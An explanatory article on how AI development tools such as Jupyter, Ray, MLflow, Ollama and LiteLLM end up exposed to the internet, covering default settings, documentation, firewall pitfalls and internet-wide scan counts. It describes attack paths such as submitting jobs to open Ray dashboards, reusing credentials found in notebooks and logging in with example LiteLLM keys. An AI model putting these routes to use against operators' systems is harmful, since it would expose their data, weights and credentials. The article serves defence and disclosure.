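# AI development environments exposed to the internet: how research data leaks and why disclosure and patching have not stopped it

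## What an AI development environment contains and what it means for it to be exposed

An AI development environment is the set of programs a team uses to build and run AI models: notebooks for writing code, schedulers that spread training over many machines, trackers that record experiments, servers that answer requests to a finished model, and the storage behind them. Most of these programs have a control page or programming interface that works over a network, usually because colleagues need to share it. A program is exposed if anyone on the public internet can connect to it. Depending on what other protections are in place, a stranger may then be able to read source code, copy training data, collect passwords for other systems, or take the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

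The danger of exposing these systems to the internet has been public for years. Anyone with access to a server running Jupyter, the standard notebook software, can run any code on it, so its developers introduced a login that is on by default in version 4.3 of the notebook server, in December 2016. The number of exposed systems has still grown. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, was first released in 2023, and *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 155,423 copies of it on the public internet by April 2025.

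### From an idea to a running service

Suppose a team at a hospital wants a language model that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. The team downloads a model whose weights are free to use and trains it further on the hospital's old letters.

The work starts in a notebook, a document in a web page that mixes text, code and results. The researcher types a few lines of code, the Jupyter server runs them, and the output appears underneath. Someone with full access to Jupyter can read, change and delete files, start a kernel (the process that executes the notebook's code) and open a terminal (a command line on the machine). In the hospital's case, the files are training scripts and patients' letters. Passwords also end up in notebooks. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes test attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team ran for clients. In one of them, a data scientist's notebook contained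 the login for the data science team's experiment tracker in plain text.

One machine is soon too slow, so the team moves the training to Ray, a framework that divides a computation among a cluster of connected machines. A researcher submits a job, Ray finds machines for it, and a dashboard shows its progress. These machines need the training code, the data, and the settings the code uses to log in to other systems. On the cloud machines Hawkins examined, those settings often included credentials for the tracker or the company's large data stores.

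Training a model takes many attempts, and developers can use MLflow to track which settings gave which result. MLflow writes the settings and scores of every run to a database and puts large files, including model weights and data files, in artifact storage, which is often rented cloud storage. It also has a model registry, a catalogue of model versions with a record of the run that produced each one. A thief can use the registry to see which weights are worth taking. The thief may not need the password to the storage, because MLflow's tracking server can fetch files for users with its own credentials. When the server is set up this way, according to MLflow's *Artifact Stores* page, everyone with access to it has access to the artifacts it can fetch.

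A model server then loads the finished weights into memory and answers requests. Ollama suits a single machine, while vLLM suits a service with many simultaneous users. Besides requesting text, callers can use Ollama to list, download, copy and delete models, and vLLM to pause the service or update the weights, which may change how the model behaves. An operator (the person or organisation that runs the software) can set vLLM to require a key, but the key protects only some of the paths on the server. vLLM's *Security* page lists others that stay open even with the key switched on, including paths for running the model, pausing it and updating its weights.

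Finally, the hospital uses some paid models from outside companies through a gateway called LiteLLM. The gateway gives the hospital's applications one address for more than 100 model providers, forwards each request and records its cost. It uses the hospital's keys to those providers, which it can store encrypted, and issues substitute "virtual" keys to staff and applications. Administrators create virtual keys with a master key, so anyone who obtains the master key can use models at the hospital's expense without seeing a provider's key.

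A break-in at one of these parts usually spreads to others because they are configured to trust one another. Hawkins used the login from the notebook to enter the MLflow tracker and download a registered model. In another test, the team replaced a stored model file with one that ran the attacker's commands when a machine loaded it. Both tests began with stolen credentials, so they don't show how often attackers get in through exposed systems. Hawkins does list access without a login as a possible starting point, and the later steps would be much the same.

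### Why some of these tools run any code they receive

Notebooks and job schedulers are built to let users run their own code on a server, which on an ordinary website would be about the worst flaw possible. Jupyter's developers write, "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," and they do not want to limit what a notebook can do. Ray also runs whatever code it receives and, according to its *Security* page, does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection." A rootkit hides an intruder on a machine, and an S3 bucket is a folder in Amazon's cloud storage.

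A training job reads large files, opens network connections and keeps the processors busy for days. A program that steals the files or mines cryptocurrency does the same things, so it is hard to see how Ray could tell them apart by their behavior. Checking who sent the code is more useful, but Ray leaves most of that check to the network around it. Its developers expect a Ray cluster to run in a controlled network and receive only trusted code.

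Access to the control page is therefore close to control of the machine. A stranger who can reach Ray's dashboard can submit a job through it, just as a researcher would. Ray's components also exchange data in a Python format called pickle, and a pickled object can contain instructions that run when the receiver unpacks it, so sending data can amount to sending code. Jupyter's developers consider permission to use a kernel or a terminal usually equivalent to having all the other permissions. An intruder gets only the rights of the account that runs the program, and a careful operator can keep those narrow, but the account still needs access to the data, code and credentials that the research depends on.

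MLflow's tracker stores experiment data, Ollama serves models, and LiteLLM forwards requests to models. None of them normally runs a visitor's code, but a stranger who reaches an open tracker can still copy or overwrite the data it stores.

### How a program comes to face the internet

A machine on a network has an IP address, a number to which other machines send data. Private addresses work only inside one organisation's network, but anyone on the internet can send a request to a public address. A port is a second number that identifies one program on the machine. Ollama normally uses port 11434 and MLflow port 5000, so a stranger looking for either knows which port to try.

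A program's bind address determines which network interfaces it listens on. A program bound to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, receives requests only from its own machine, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every interface the machine has. Ollama and MLflow both bind to loopback by default, but an operator can change this with one setting.

There are ordinary reasons to change this setting. Many teams run their tools in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs and usually give it a small network of its own. Inside a container, loopback means the container itself, so a program that listens only there cannot receive requests from outside. MLflow's developers note that a server in a container therefore typically has to listen on all interfaces. The operator then "publishes" the port, which links it to a port on the host machine. With Docker, the best-known container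 software, this makes the program available to the outside world as well as to the host. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* page calls this behaviour insecure by default.

A firewall may still stop the request. It checks each incoming connection against a list of rules and drops any that no rule allows. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, calls its version a security group, and the rules specify which source addresses and ports are allowed. A new group admits no incoming traffic until the operator adds a rule. AWS advises against opening remote login to all addresses, but says this is acceptable for a short time in a test environment. A machine for AI experiments is almost by definition a test environment, and a rule meant to be temporary stays in force until somebody removes it.

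Even a program that listens only on loopback, behind a strict firewall, can still be reached from the internet. Ollama's documentation, for example, has instructions for using tunnelling services, which open a connection outwards from the machine and carry requests from the internet back through it.

The login comes last. It may be a password or a token, which is a long random string that the caller sends with a request. The login determines what the program will do for callers once they have connected, but it doesn't restrict who can connect.

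### Reachable, unauthenticated, vulnerable, compromised

Reports on exposed AI systems often run these four words together. The hospital's notebook server, on a rented cloud machine, can show the difference.

At first, the security group allows connections only from the hospital's own addresses. Then a researcher who wants to work from home adds a rule that allows connections from any address. The server is now exposed, meaning it can be reached from the internet, but a stranger who connects still gets a login page. Some weeks later, a colleague who is tired of pasting in the token sets both the token and the password to blank. Jupyter allows this, though its developers recommend against it unless something else controls access. The server is now also unauthenticated, meaning it answers requests without checking who sends them, so a stranger who connects can open a terminal on it.

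So far the software has worked as designed. If the colleague had instead left the token alone, but the installed version had a programming error that let certain requests bypass the check, the server would be vulnerable. It would be just as vulnerable behind the original firewall rule, although no outsider could exploit the error there.

Compromised means somebody has used an opening. Say a visitor finds the key to the hospital's artifact storage in a notebook and copies it. The hospital then notices the firewall rule and deletes it, which takes the server off the internet. The visitor still has the key, and if it works from any address, they can still get to the letters and the weights until the hospital revokes the key.

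The four conditions also need different evidence. A connection attempt shows whether a service is reachable, and a request without credentials shows whether it answers. Outsiders mostly infer vulnerability from a version number, which can mislead if the operator has turned off the faulty feature. To confirm a compromise, investigators usually need the machine's logs, traces the intruder left in public view, or stolen material that turns up elsewhere.

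A service that can be reached from the internet may not answer requests without a login, and the share that do varies by kind of service. Hou and colleagues used an internet search engine to find 320,102 reachable services of 15 kinds, then sent requests without a login to a sample of most kinds. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered, compared with 53 of 379 Jupyter servers (14%). Even the 14% probably overstates the danger, because the study's breakdown shows that the only Jupyter function that answered was one that gives system information such as the version. None of the 6 file functions or the 13 functions for sessions and kernels answered. It would therefore be roughly right to call every reachable Ollama server "open", but badly wrong to say the same of Jupyter servers.

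### Coding flaws and misconfigurations

A coding flaw is an error in the program. Hou and colleagues cite one in Ollama that let outsiders run code on the server, and one in Open WebUI, a web page often installed alongside it, that let them upload arbitrary files. The vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) can fix such an error once, and each operator can then remove it by installing the fixed version.

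A misconfiguration is a setting that gives access the operator did not intend. The hospital's empty token and its firewall rule are both examples. A new version of Jupyter would not normally change either, because upgrades are supposed to preserve the operator's settings. New software can help by offering a safer option, such as the built-in token login that Ray has had since version 2.52.0. The operator still has to install that version and make sure the login is on, and Ray's developers still want the cluster on an isolated network.

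Researchers and vendors can disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a program ships without a login and its manual tells operators to keep it off the internet, a researcher may call the missing login a flaw while the vendor calls it a design decision, as happened with Ray. The distinction matters because the public systems for handling security problems are designed around flaws.

Its basic unit is the CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public identifier for one reported vulnerability. The Ollama error above is CVE-2024-37032. Vendors, operators and scanning tools use the identifier to refer to the same vulnerability. A CVE counts as "disputed" when a party, often the vendor, denies that it is a vulnerability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities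 (KEV) catalog. US federal civilian agencies must address its entries by a deadline. Every entry needs a CVE, so the hospital's blank password could never appear there, no matter how many intruders used it.

Coordinated disclosure is the custom of reporting a problem privately and publishing only after the responsible party has had time to act. Jupyter's developers, for example, give an email address for reporting errors in their code or its security model. One message to the vendor can start the repair of a coding flaw for all users, but each misconfigured server has its own operator, whom the finder must first identify. More than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had only a numerical address, with no valid domain name that could help trace the operator.

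## What default settings and documentation tell operators to do

The default settings of these tools usually don't expose a server to the internet. Ollama, MLflow, Jupyter and the Ray dashboard all listen on loopback until somebody changes the bind address. Servers tend to become exposed when operators follow instructions for changing it, whether from the vendor or somebody else.

### The defaults in late 2026

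Ray has two rows in the table because its login depends on how the operator starts it. The operator can run a script that starts a small cluster on the same machine, or manually start the head node, the machine that coordinates a cluster.

| Tool | Listens by default on | Login by default | What the documentation advises or shows | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, started by a script | Loopback (dashboard) | On; Ray creates the token | Keep the cluster on an isolated network; do not make the dashboard public without authentication | Version 2.60.1, November 2026 |
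| Ray, head node started by hand | Loopback (dashboard) | Off, with a warning, unless a token already exists | Same advice; the container example listens on all interfaces | Version 2.60.1, November 2026; container example from 2024 |
| Ollama | Loopback | None | The Mac and Linux examples listen on all interfaces | Defaults as of August 2026 |
| MLflow | Loopback | None in early 2023; optional since | A server in a container typically has to listen on all interfaces | Login as of 2023 |
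| Jupyter | Loopback | On | Keep the login unless something else controls access | Login on since version 4.3, December 2016 |

Ray's token login was off by default until version 2.59, which turns it on for clusters that a script starts on one machine. Version 2.59.0 came out on October 2, 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*. By the end of November, the newest release was 2.60.1. According to the documentation for the upcoming Ray 2.61, every cluster will need a token unless the operator opts out, and a head node without one will fail to start.

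Old defaults stay in use for a while after a vendor changes them. When 2.59.0 was the newest version, more than half of the past quarter's downloads were of versions 2.53 to 2.58, which include the login but leave it off by default. That count includes downloads by automated builds, and much of the quarter fell before 2.59.0 was released, so it doesn't show operators were avoiding the new default.

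Open WebUI also asks visitors to sign in unless the operator turns this off, and LiteLLM relies on a master key that the operator has to choose. But Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes AI projects whose sample container files contain fixed credentials. Those files are public, so if an operator copies one unchanged, anyone can look up the credentials and log in. Marr works for Intruder, which sells monitoring of exposed systems, and doesn't say how many projects have this fault.

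### From a laptop to an open control page

Suppose a researcher at the hospital tests a training script on her laptop, and the script starts Ray. Ray prints an address beginning with "localhost", the name every computer uses for itself, and the dashboard opens in her browser after she pastes in the token. Ray's *Cluster Management CLI* gives localhost as the dashboard's default address, so nobody else in the building can open it.

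The laptop is too slow for the real training run, so she rents a machine with a GPU and manually starts a head node there, inside a container. The new machine has no token, so Ray starts without requiring a login and writes a warning to its log. She opens the localhost address in her browser again and gets an error, because on her laptop "localhost" still refers to the laptop.

Next she publishes the container's port, but the page still fails to load because the dashboard listens only on the container's loopback address. A user on Ray's forum described the same problem in *About Dashboard inside Docker*. The user had published port 8265, and Docker's listing confirmed it, but the dashboard would not open. The answer was to make the dashboard listen on all interfaces.

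A 2024 copy of Ray's getting-started page has a similar note that Docker users must set the dashboard's address themselves. It gives 0.0.0.0 as the example value, without any caution. Another forum thread, *Can't access ray server outside docker container*, includes a complete setup of this kind, with the dashboard on all interfaces and its port published. The user had also given the container "privileged" status, which removes most of the barriers between a container and the machine it runs on. This setup might do no harm behind a home router, which normally drops unrequested incoming connections. But rented machines often have a public address and no router in front of them.

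The researcher copies the setting, but the page still doesn't load because the machine's security group blocks the request. She adds a rule for port 8265, which has to specify the source addresses to allow. The hospital's range would be the right choice, but she also works at home and on the train, where her address keeps changing. She picks "any address" because it works everywhere.

The dashboard now opens without a token, and anyone who finds the address can open it and submit a job. Every change she made was a normal response to a page that would not load, and none required her to ignore an error. She notices at once when a setting is too strict because the page breaks, but the dashboard looks the same to her whether one person or the whole internet can reach it. The only sign of trouble was the warning in the log of a program that was otherwise working. Under version 2.61, she would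 have had to create a token or deliberately turn the login off when she started the head node.

She could have avoided all of this with an SSH tunnel. SSH is the standard encrypted remote login, which she already uses to control the rented machine, and it can also carry other traffic. With one extra option, the SSH program on her laptop listens on the laptop's port 8265, encrypts whatever the browser sends there and passes it to the rented machine, where the SSH server forwards it to the dashboard. The request reaches the dashboard from its own machine, so the dashboard can keep listening only on loopback. If the dashboard runs in a container, it has to listen on the container's interfaces, but she can publish the port only on the host's loopback address. The security group then needs to allow only SSH, which requires a login.

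Ray's page on configuring the dashboard gives the command for setting up the tunnel and describes a shortcut that does it automatically for clusters started with Ray's own launcher. The tunnel takes less work than the route she followed, but she would have to know about it, and she wouldn't learn about it from an error message saying the connection was refused.

An SSH tunnel closes when the session ends, and each colleague needs an account on the machine, so it is a clumsy way to share a tracker with twenty people or to connect an application that sends requests all day. For shared access, Ray's developers call for a proxy, a server in front of the dashboard that either requires a login or admits only trusted networks.

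### Why the machine's own firewall may not help

Many Linux machines have their own firewall in addition to any the cloud provider supplies. On Ubuntu, operators usually manage it with a program called ufw. If the dashboard runs in a Docker container with a published port, it may still be exposed even if the operator has set ufw to block everything except SSH.

An operator can check ufw's settings, see port 8265 listed as closed, and still have an open dashboard because of the order in which Linux handles incoming packets. When Docker publishes a port, it adds its own rules to the system's packet filter. One of them changes an incoming packet's destination from the machine's address to the container's private address before Linux applies the firewall rules. Linux then treats the packet as traffic passing through the machine and checks it against a separate list of rules. The operator's ufw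 rules are on the list for packets addressed to the machine itself, and Docker has already added a rule to the other list that lets the packet through.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes the same weakness for outgoing traffic. The researchers built a decoy AI server in a container and had to prevent intruders from using it to attack others. Ordinary firewall settings do not intercept traffic that the container software has already permitted, so the researchers blocked outgoing connections with a lower-level rule tied to the account that ran the decoy.

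They also point out that the standard way of publishing ports can replace every visitor's address with that of the container network's gateway, without giving an error. An operator who checks the tool's log to see who has been connecting would then find the same internal address for colleagues and strangers.

A cloud security group is not affected, because it filters traffic before it reaches the machine. The rule that the researcher at the hospital added to her security group therefore determined whether her dashboard was exposed. On a rented machine with a public address and no such outer firewall, the dashboard would have been open as soon as it listened on all interfaces behind a published port.

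### Why vendors ship tools without a login

When a program can be reached only from its own machine, a login protects it only from other people and programs on that machine, and Ray's developers assume that the operator trusts those. Ollama also starts out as a program for one person's computer. Both tools later became useful to teams, and by then many people had built scripts that sent requests without a password.

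Adding a login at that stage causes trouble. Every node in a Ray cluster needs the same token, and so does every computer that sends work to the cluster. In the current releases, an additional node ignores the token unless the operator also changes a separate setting. Without that change, it cannot join a head node that requires the token, even if both run on the same computer and the token file is present. From version 2.61, programs that collect performance figures will also need the token unless the operator exempts them.

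This helps explain why the change has come in stages. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, designed the login so that programs pass the token along automatically and developers notice it as little as possible, but still shipped the feature switched off. VulnCheck, a security company, treated that default as a vulnerability in version 2.52.0 and noted that Anyscale planned to change it in a future release. In the current documentation, Ray's developers tell operators to distribute tokens before upgrading to 2.61, because machines without the right token will no longer be able to connect.

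The vendors' case rests partly on convenience, but Ray's developers also argue that a login inside the software shouldn't be the main defence, and they have a point. A Ray token never expires, crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, and is stored by default in a plain text file. Trusting the token alone to protect a cluster on the open internet is a considerable risk. But that is a reason to have both a login and an isolated network, as Ray's developers now recommend, rather than a reason to have no login.

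Ray's developers also knew early on that some operators would have no isolated network. In an old version of the security documentation, they conceded that running Ray on a secured network is "not always feasible". As a partial remedy, they offered a password for Redis, the database Ray then used to coordinate its machines.

Marr is harsher about the industry as a whole and blames the rush to adopt AI. After reading the source code of several tools, Marr reports that many give new users an account with full control and require no login. Some also run with administrator rights on the machine or come with badly configured container files. Haste is a plausible cause, but reading code can't establish it. Ray's history suggests that design assumptions can cause the same problems without any rush.

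### Why operators do not supply the isolation

Ray's security page divides responsibility between developers, who write programs that use Ray, and "platform providers", who supply the machines and must keep the network under control. In a large company these may be different departments, but the researcher with the rented GPU fills both roles and may not know that she is responsible for the network.

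Ray can be well protected when a vendor handles its security. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's platform for running AI software inside companies automatically applies network isolation, authentication and access control to every Ray cluster created on it. Anyscale manages the login for customers of its hosted service. So the operators most likely to lack protection are those who install the free software themselves on rented machines, and they are also the least likely to have security staff.

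In early 2023 the MLflow tracker had no login of its own. An operator who wanted one could put a password-protected web server in front of it, a routine task for a system administrator. Constantin reported in *Protect AI Discovers AI Zero Day in Popular MLOps System* that almost none of the MLflow servers on the public internet had this protection. This finding leaves out servers kept on internal networks, so it doesn't show that operators in general were careless.

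Operators of test machines have another reason to skip setting up a proxy and user accounts. They expect the machine to be gone by the end of the week, so half a day of setup does not seem worthwhile.

Other operators believe their servers are already isolated. Marr found some open servers running Flowise, a tool for building chatbots, whose owners "clearly thought" they were internal. Marr inferred this from what was on the servers, since the owners gave no account of their own.

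Drupal's *How to set up a provider* explains how to connect a website built with Drupal, a widely used publishing system, to an AI model. For Ollama, it tells the reader to open port 11434 in the firewall and then start the program on 0.0.0.0, citing Ollama's own FAQ for the second step. The firewall rule doesn't limit source addresses. The same commands that let in other computers on a home network let in anyone on the internet when run on a server with a public address and no outer firewall.

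Makers of software that connects to Ollama also leave the login to the network. Adobe's *Ollama- LLM configuration field reference* (May 2026), which covers linking an Adobe product to Ollama, says that the connection uses no key and that the host and network handle authentication. An operator could follow both companies' instructions correctly and still have no login anywhere.

### Ignored warnings or a predictable result

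Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that so many AI servers are open because vendors design their tools for trusted networks and leave it to operators to provide those networks. Some operators won't, and they call the resulting exposed server "the predictable default outcome". They give Ray and Ollama as examples.

Ray's documentation has a notice headed "Danger" against making the dashboard public without authentication, and its security page has further warnings, which gives some support to the view that operators ignored clear warnings. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe the dashboard as having no login by design, but they don't mention that it listens on loopback by default. An operator has to change the bind address, and often a firewall rule too, before strangers can reach it, so "default outcome" is somewhat too strong. However, the instruction for changing the bind address is in a different place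 from the warnings. A researcher who looks up why the dashboard won't open in a container finds the note with 0.0.0.0 in it, and has no particular reason to read the security page once the dashboard works.

Ollama is a better test of why servers are left open. Its default setting is safe, yet large numbers of Ollama servers are open, so unsafe defaults can't be the whole explanation. Ignored warnings don't explain it either, because the instructions for changing the setting contain no warning.

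Ollama's *FAQ* explains in two sentences that the program listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and that operators can expose it on a network by setting the OLLAMA_HOST variable. The linked instructions for setting variables use 0.0.0.0 in both the Mac and Linux examples. The page doesn't mention that Ollama has no login or that operators should limit who can connect. Its sample proxy configuration forwards everything that arrives on the standard web port to Ollama without a password check, so an operator who uses it can make Ollama public while the program itself still listens on loopback. The page's one example of running an Ollama container also publishes the port, although the example is about something else.

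Hammouchi and Lenzini claim more than this evidence supports. They call 0.0.0.0 Ollama's "documented multi-user configuration" and say that this makes exposure to the whole network the recommended way to run it. The FAQ explains how to reach Ollama from another machine, but it doesn't use the term "multi-user" or recommend the setting. Their main argument still holds. The safe default covers one person on one computer. When that person wants to use a second computer, the example to copy opens Ollama to every network the machine is on, and nothing beside it explains what the old setting was protecting.

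The risk can be explained briefly. centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from a hosting company, covers the same variable and states in its opening lines that changing it "turns an unauthenticated local API into an unauthenticated network API". Its second half explains how to secure the server.

Documentation can't show which page a given operator read, and some people presumably open their servers on purpose. Still, Marr's sample gives some idea of how much the vendor's default matters. Of more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers, 24 had no login, whereas 1,652 of about 5,200 Ollama servers answered without one. The two programs attract different users, and Marr found the servers through domain names, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", which misses machines with only a numerical address. Even so, carelessness is an unlikely explanation for so wide a gap, since people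 often install the two programs together. Operators seem to keep a login that comes with the software, but many don't add one to software that lacks it.

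## What internet-wide scans have counted

Marr's figures come from an internet scan, as do nearly all published counts of exposed AI systems. Scans are good evidence that many copies of a program are reachable from the internet, but much weaker evidence of exactly how many. Published counts for Ray range from a few hundred to more than a million.

### How a scan produces a number

IPv4, the older and still the main system of internet addresses, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to try them all. Companies such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys scan continuously and let customers search the results, and most researchers use these indexes instead of scanning for themselves. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by employees of Censys, explains how that company's index works.

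Censys first tries to open a connection to a port. A reply shows only that something is listening, so the scanner connects again to identify the type of service, for example by requesting a web page, and stores the reply. Censys then compares that reply with about 10,000 fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a pattern typical of one product, such as the title of its start page or a line in the header, the technical details a web server sends before a page. A machine is indexed as an Ollama server because its reply matched a pattern for Ollama.

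Censys checks around 100 common ports on every address each day, but takes nine months to scan all 65,000. When its researchers started 100 decoy machines in Google's cloud, Censys found them after 12 hours on average and Shodan after 77. The decoys used common ports, so a Ray dashboard might take longer to find. Still, opening a firewall for a few days can be enough to get a machine indexed.

Many scans count every installation of a product they identify, without testing whether it can be accessed without a password. The non-profit Shadowserver reports these two kinds of result separately. According to its *Dashboard overview*, its "population" data count exposed services without assessing their security.

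Indexes also list some servers that have since gone offline and some services twice. Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in five indexes and then tried to reach the listed services. They estimate that 92% of Censys's records were accurate, 68% of Shodan's and only 20% of FOFA's, and that about a third of FOFA's were duplicates. These estimates come from Censys, which competes with the other indexes, but the test is simple enough for its rivals to repeat.

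A loose fingerprint can distort a count more than old data can. Shodan listed about 216,000 systems running CODESYS, a program for industrial controllers, while Censys could confirm about 2,600. Shodan's pattern matched replies on the right port that contained the words "operating" and "system", which often appear on ordinary web pages. Some machines also answer on every port with nearly the same page. They are a tiny fraction of all machines, but in a scan of every port they produce more records than all genuine services combined.

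### Where researchers stop

Censys does not exploit vulnerabilities, bypass logins or try to reach devices behind a home router. It normally identifies its scanners, and it stops scanning networks whose owners ask it to. Even so, a correctly formed request from Censys once triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, and Censys had to halt that scan until Juniper had a patch.

Critics have argued that a scanner should record only that a service exists, because anything more may invade privacy. Durumeric and colleagues reply that nobody could tell from that alone which systems are at risk or whom to warn. The law is also unclear in borderline cases. Statutes against computer intrusion, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbid access without authorisation. Loading a page that a server offers to everyone is easier to defend than using a password, even a published one.

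Researchers who study AI servers work close to this line. Marr sent Ollama servers only the word "Hello", which briefly put strangers' machines to work. Hou and colleagues describe their requests as non-destructive and read-only, yet they report how many Ollama servers responded on the functions for deleting, copying and creating models. They don't explain how they tested these functions without changing anything. They could have sent an incomplete request and checked whether the server rejected it because it was incomplete or because the sender wasn't authorized.

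### Fifteen products, mostly one problem

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA for 15 products on April 20, 2025, and checked some results by hand to improve the fingerprints. They took 158 functions from the products' documentation and tried them on a sample of each product. The sample sizes were meant to estimate each share to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. They left out two products whose functions vary too much between installations.

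| Software | Main use | Services found | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80%) |
| Open WebUI | Chat page | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.5%) |
| Jan | Chat page | 28,445 | 5 of 380 (1.3%) |
| NextChat | Chat page | 25,883 | 1 of 379 (0.3%) |
| Jupyter | Notebooks | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (14%) |
| ComfyUI | Building image and text workflows | 15,219 | 42 of 375 (11%) |
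| Gradio | Model demonstrations | 9,729 | 60 of 370 (16%) |
| vLLM | Serving models to many users | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (2.8%) |
| FastAPI | Building programming interfaces | 4,526 | Left out |
| llama.cpp | Running models | 4,234 | 36 of 353 (10%) |
| AnythingLLM | Questioning a model about documents | 3,766 | Left out |
| GPT4All | Running models | 2,572 | 13 of 335 (3.9%) |
| Text Generation Web UI | Chat page | 2,051 | 2 of 324 (0.6%) |
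| Ray Serve | Serving models from a Ray cluster | 365 | 1 of 188 (0.5%) |
| Llamafile | Running a model from a single file | 39 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The study's headline finding of widespread unauthenticated access is mostly about Ollama, which accounts for almost half of the services counted. Applying each product's sampled rate to its full count gives roughly 133,000 services that would allow access without authentication, and about 94% of those are Ollama servers. Among the other 12 products combined, about 5% of services would allow it.

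A low rate doesn't always mean good protection. Some services refused the request because it lacked a login, but others replied that the requested page did not exist, and servers that had gone offline since FOFA last scanned them would not have answered at all. Jan's rate may be low because some of the 28,445 matches are unrelated websites. Its fingerprint relied on the page title, and "Jan" is also a first name and the short form of January.

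Of the 384 Ollama servers, 289 listed their models, 220 responded on the function for generating text and 109 on the one for deleting a model, but only 9 gave their version number. Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had restricted the version function. It would be strange to restrict that and leave deletion open, so the difference may come from how the researchers sent the requests or classified the replies. The 289 is probably the most useful figure, since listing models is a simple request with an unambiguous answer.

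Hou and colleagues found 129,811 services, or just over 40%, using plain HTTP, which sends everything unencrypted. A login protects less on such a connection, because anyone who controls part of the route can copy the password or token.

FOFA's total of 155,423 for Ollama is uncertain, and nobody has reconciled it with a much lower count from 2026. An unsigned article on longform.social (2026) puts the number of exposed Ollama servers at 25,000 to 30,000 in May 2026, based on Shodan and Censys. That is at most a fifth of FOFA's count from a year earlier. Outdated records can't explain the whole gap, since 80% of the sampled servers answered, unless the researchers had removed dead ones first. If a third of FOFA's records were duplicates and a fifth were dead, about 80,000 servers would remain.

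### What the default explains

Marr took domain names from public logs of certificates for encrypted connections. These names led to about 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. About 32% of the Ollama servers and 0.2% of the Open WebUI servers answered without a login. The rate was 8% for Langflow (25 of about 300) and 3.5% for Flowise (92 of about 2,650), both chatbot builders.

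The gap between Ollama and Open WebUI is about 160-fold in Marr's data and about 150-fold in Hou and colleagues' samples, which were drawn in a completely different way. The agreement makes it unlikely that Marr's result is a quirk of using certificate logs, and it strengthens the case that Open WebUI's built-in login accounts for the gap. Langflow and Flowise add little to that case, because Marr doesn't give each product's default and 25 servers is a small sample.

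Marr's 32% probably understates how many Ollama servers answer at least some requests without a login. Marr reports sending the "Hello" only to servers that listed a model. If that is exact, all of them had already answered one request without a login, and Hou and colleagues would have counted every one as responsive. A server might list a model but fail to reply to the "Hello" because the model is too big for its memory. Servers with a domain name and a certificate may also sit behind a web server that blocks some requests.

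Marr describes the problem as growing, because Cisco had found 18% of Ollama servers open in the same way in September 2025. But in Hou and colleagues' April 2025 sample, 57% responded on the text function. In chronological order, the three figures fall and then rise, but differences in method could explain the whole pattern.

Scan results also depend on what counts as a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, counted 36,769 exposed AI services and found an "HTTP authentication gate" on only 2% of them. Such a gate normally means that the server demands a password before it sends any page. Open WebUI sends its page first and then asks the visitor to sign in, so a test for this gate could class a well-protected chat server as open.

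*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz examined 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways and that 294 of them (9.6%) either accepted an example master key or needed no login. The headline of The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) says the gateways accepted the example key. Both are correct, because 191 of the 294 had no key set and so accepted any key, including the example. The other 103 still used the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide. As of September 9, 2026, the guide still included that key, above a comment telling operators to replace it.

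LiteLLM's rate, roughly 10%, falls between those of Ollama and Open WebUI. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but the order is consistent with the three tools' default settings. LiteLLM has since tightened its defaults. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key gave every visitor full administrator rights.

Wiz also went further than Censys would by trying the example key on gateways that had a key set, which amounts to logging in as their administrator. Without that test, Wiz would have missed the 103 gateways whose login looked normal from outside.

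### How fast exposure is growing

Repeated scans by one company are better evidence of a trend than comparisons between studies. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, cites Censys's annual report, which counted 164,088 addresses with AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63% in nine months. Industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery and utilities, rose by about 4% in two and a half years. At a steady pace, AI software would grow by about 92% a year and industrial systems by 1.5%.

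In its preview, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. The final report covers 44 products but lists fewer addresses at both dates. Censys also removed some industrial systems in August 2026 after deciding they were probably not real. The growth rate for AI software changed little, from 61% in the preview to 63% in the final report, which suggests that it is more reliable than either total.

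Much of the growth is in software that few people would call an AI development environment. The product with the most hosts is n8n, which automates office workflows with or without an AI model. It has 113,926 hosts, or about 43% of the total if each has its own address. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, had no control panel until January 5, 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by April 7. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gives a lower figure of more than 54,000. OpenClaw could account for about half of the nine-month increase if Censys included it among the 44 products.

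Censys reports that the number of exposed Langflow servers grew by 169% over the nine months, and the number of exposed LiteLLM gateways by 97%. More people now use these programs, so the growth doesn't mean that operators have become more careless. Sabin notes that the findings don't establish whether the systems are exploitable.

Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan in February 2026. A second scan in August returned more than 85,000, almost 28 times as many. According to The Hacker News, Wiz believes most of these are honeypots (decoy systems that record what attackers do) or test systems. Censys saw the number of exposed gateways roughly double, so comparing the two totals without checking them would greatly overstate the growth.

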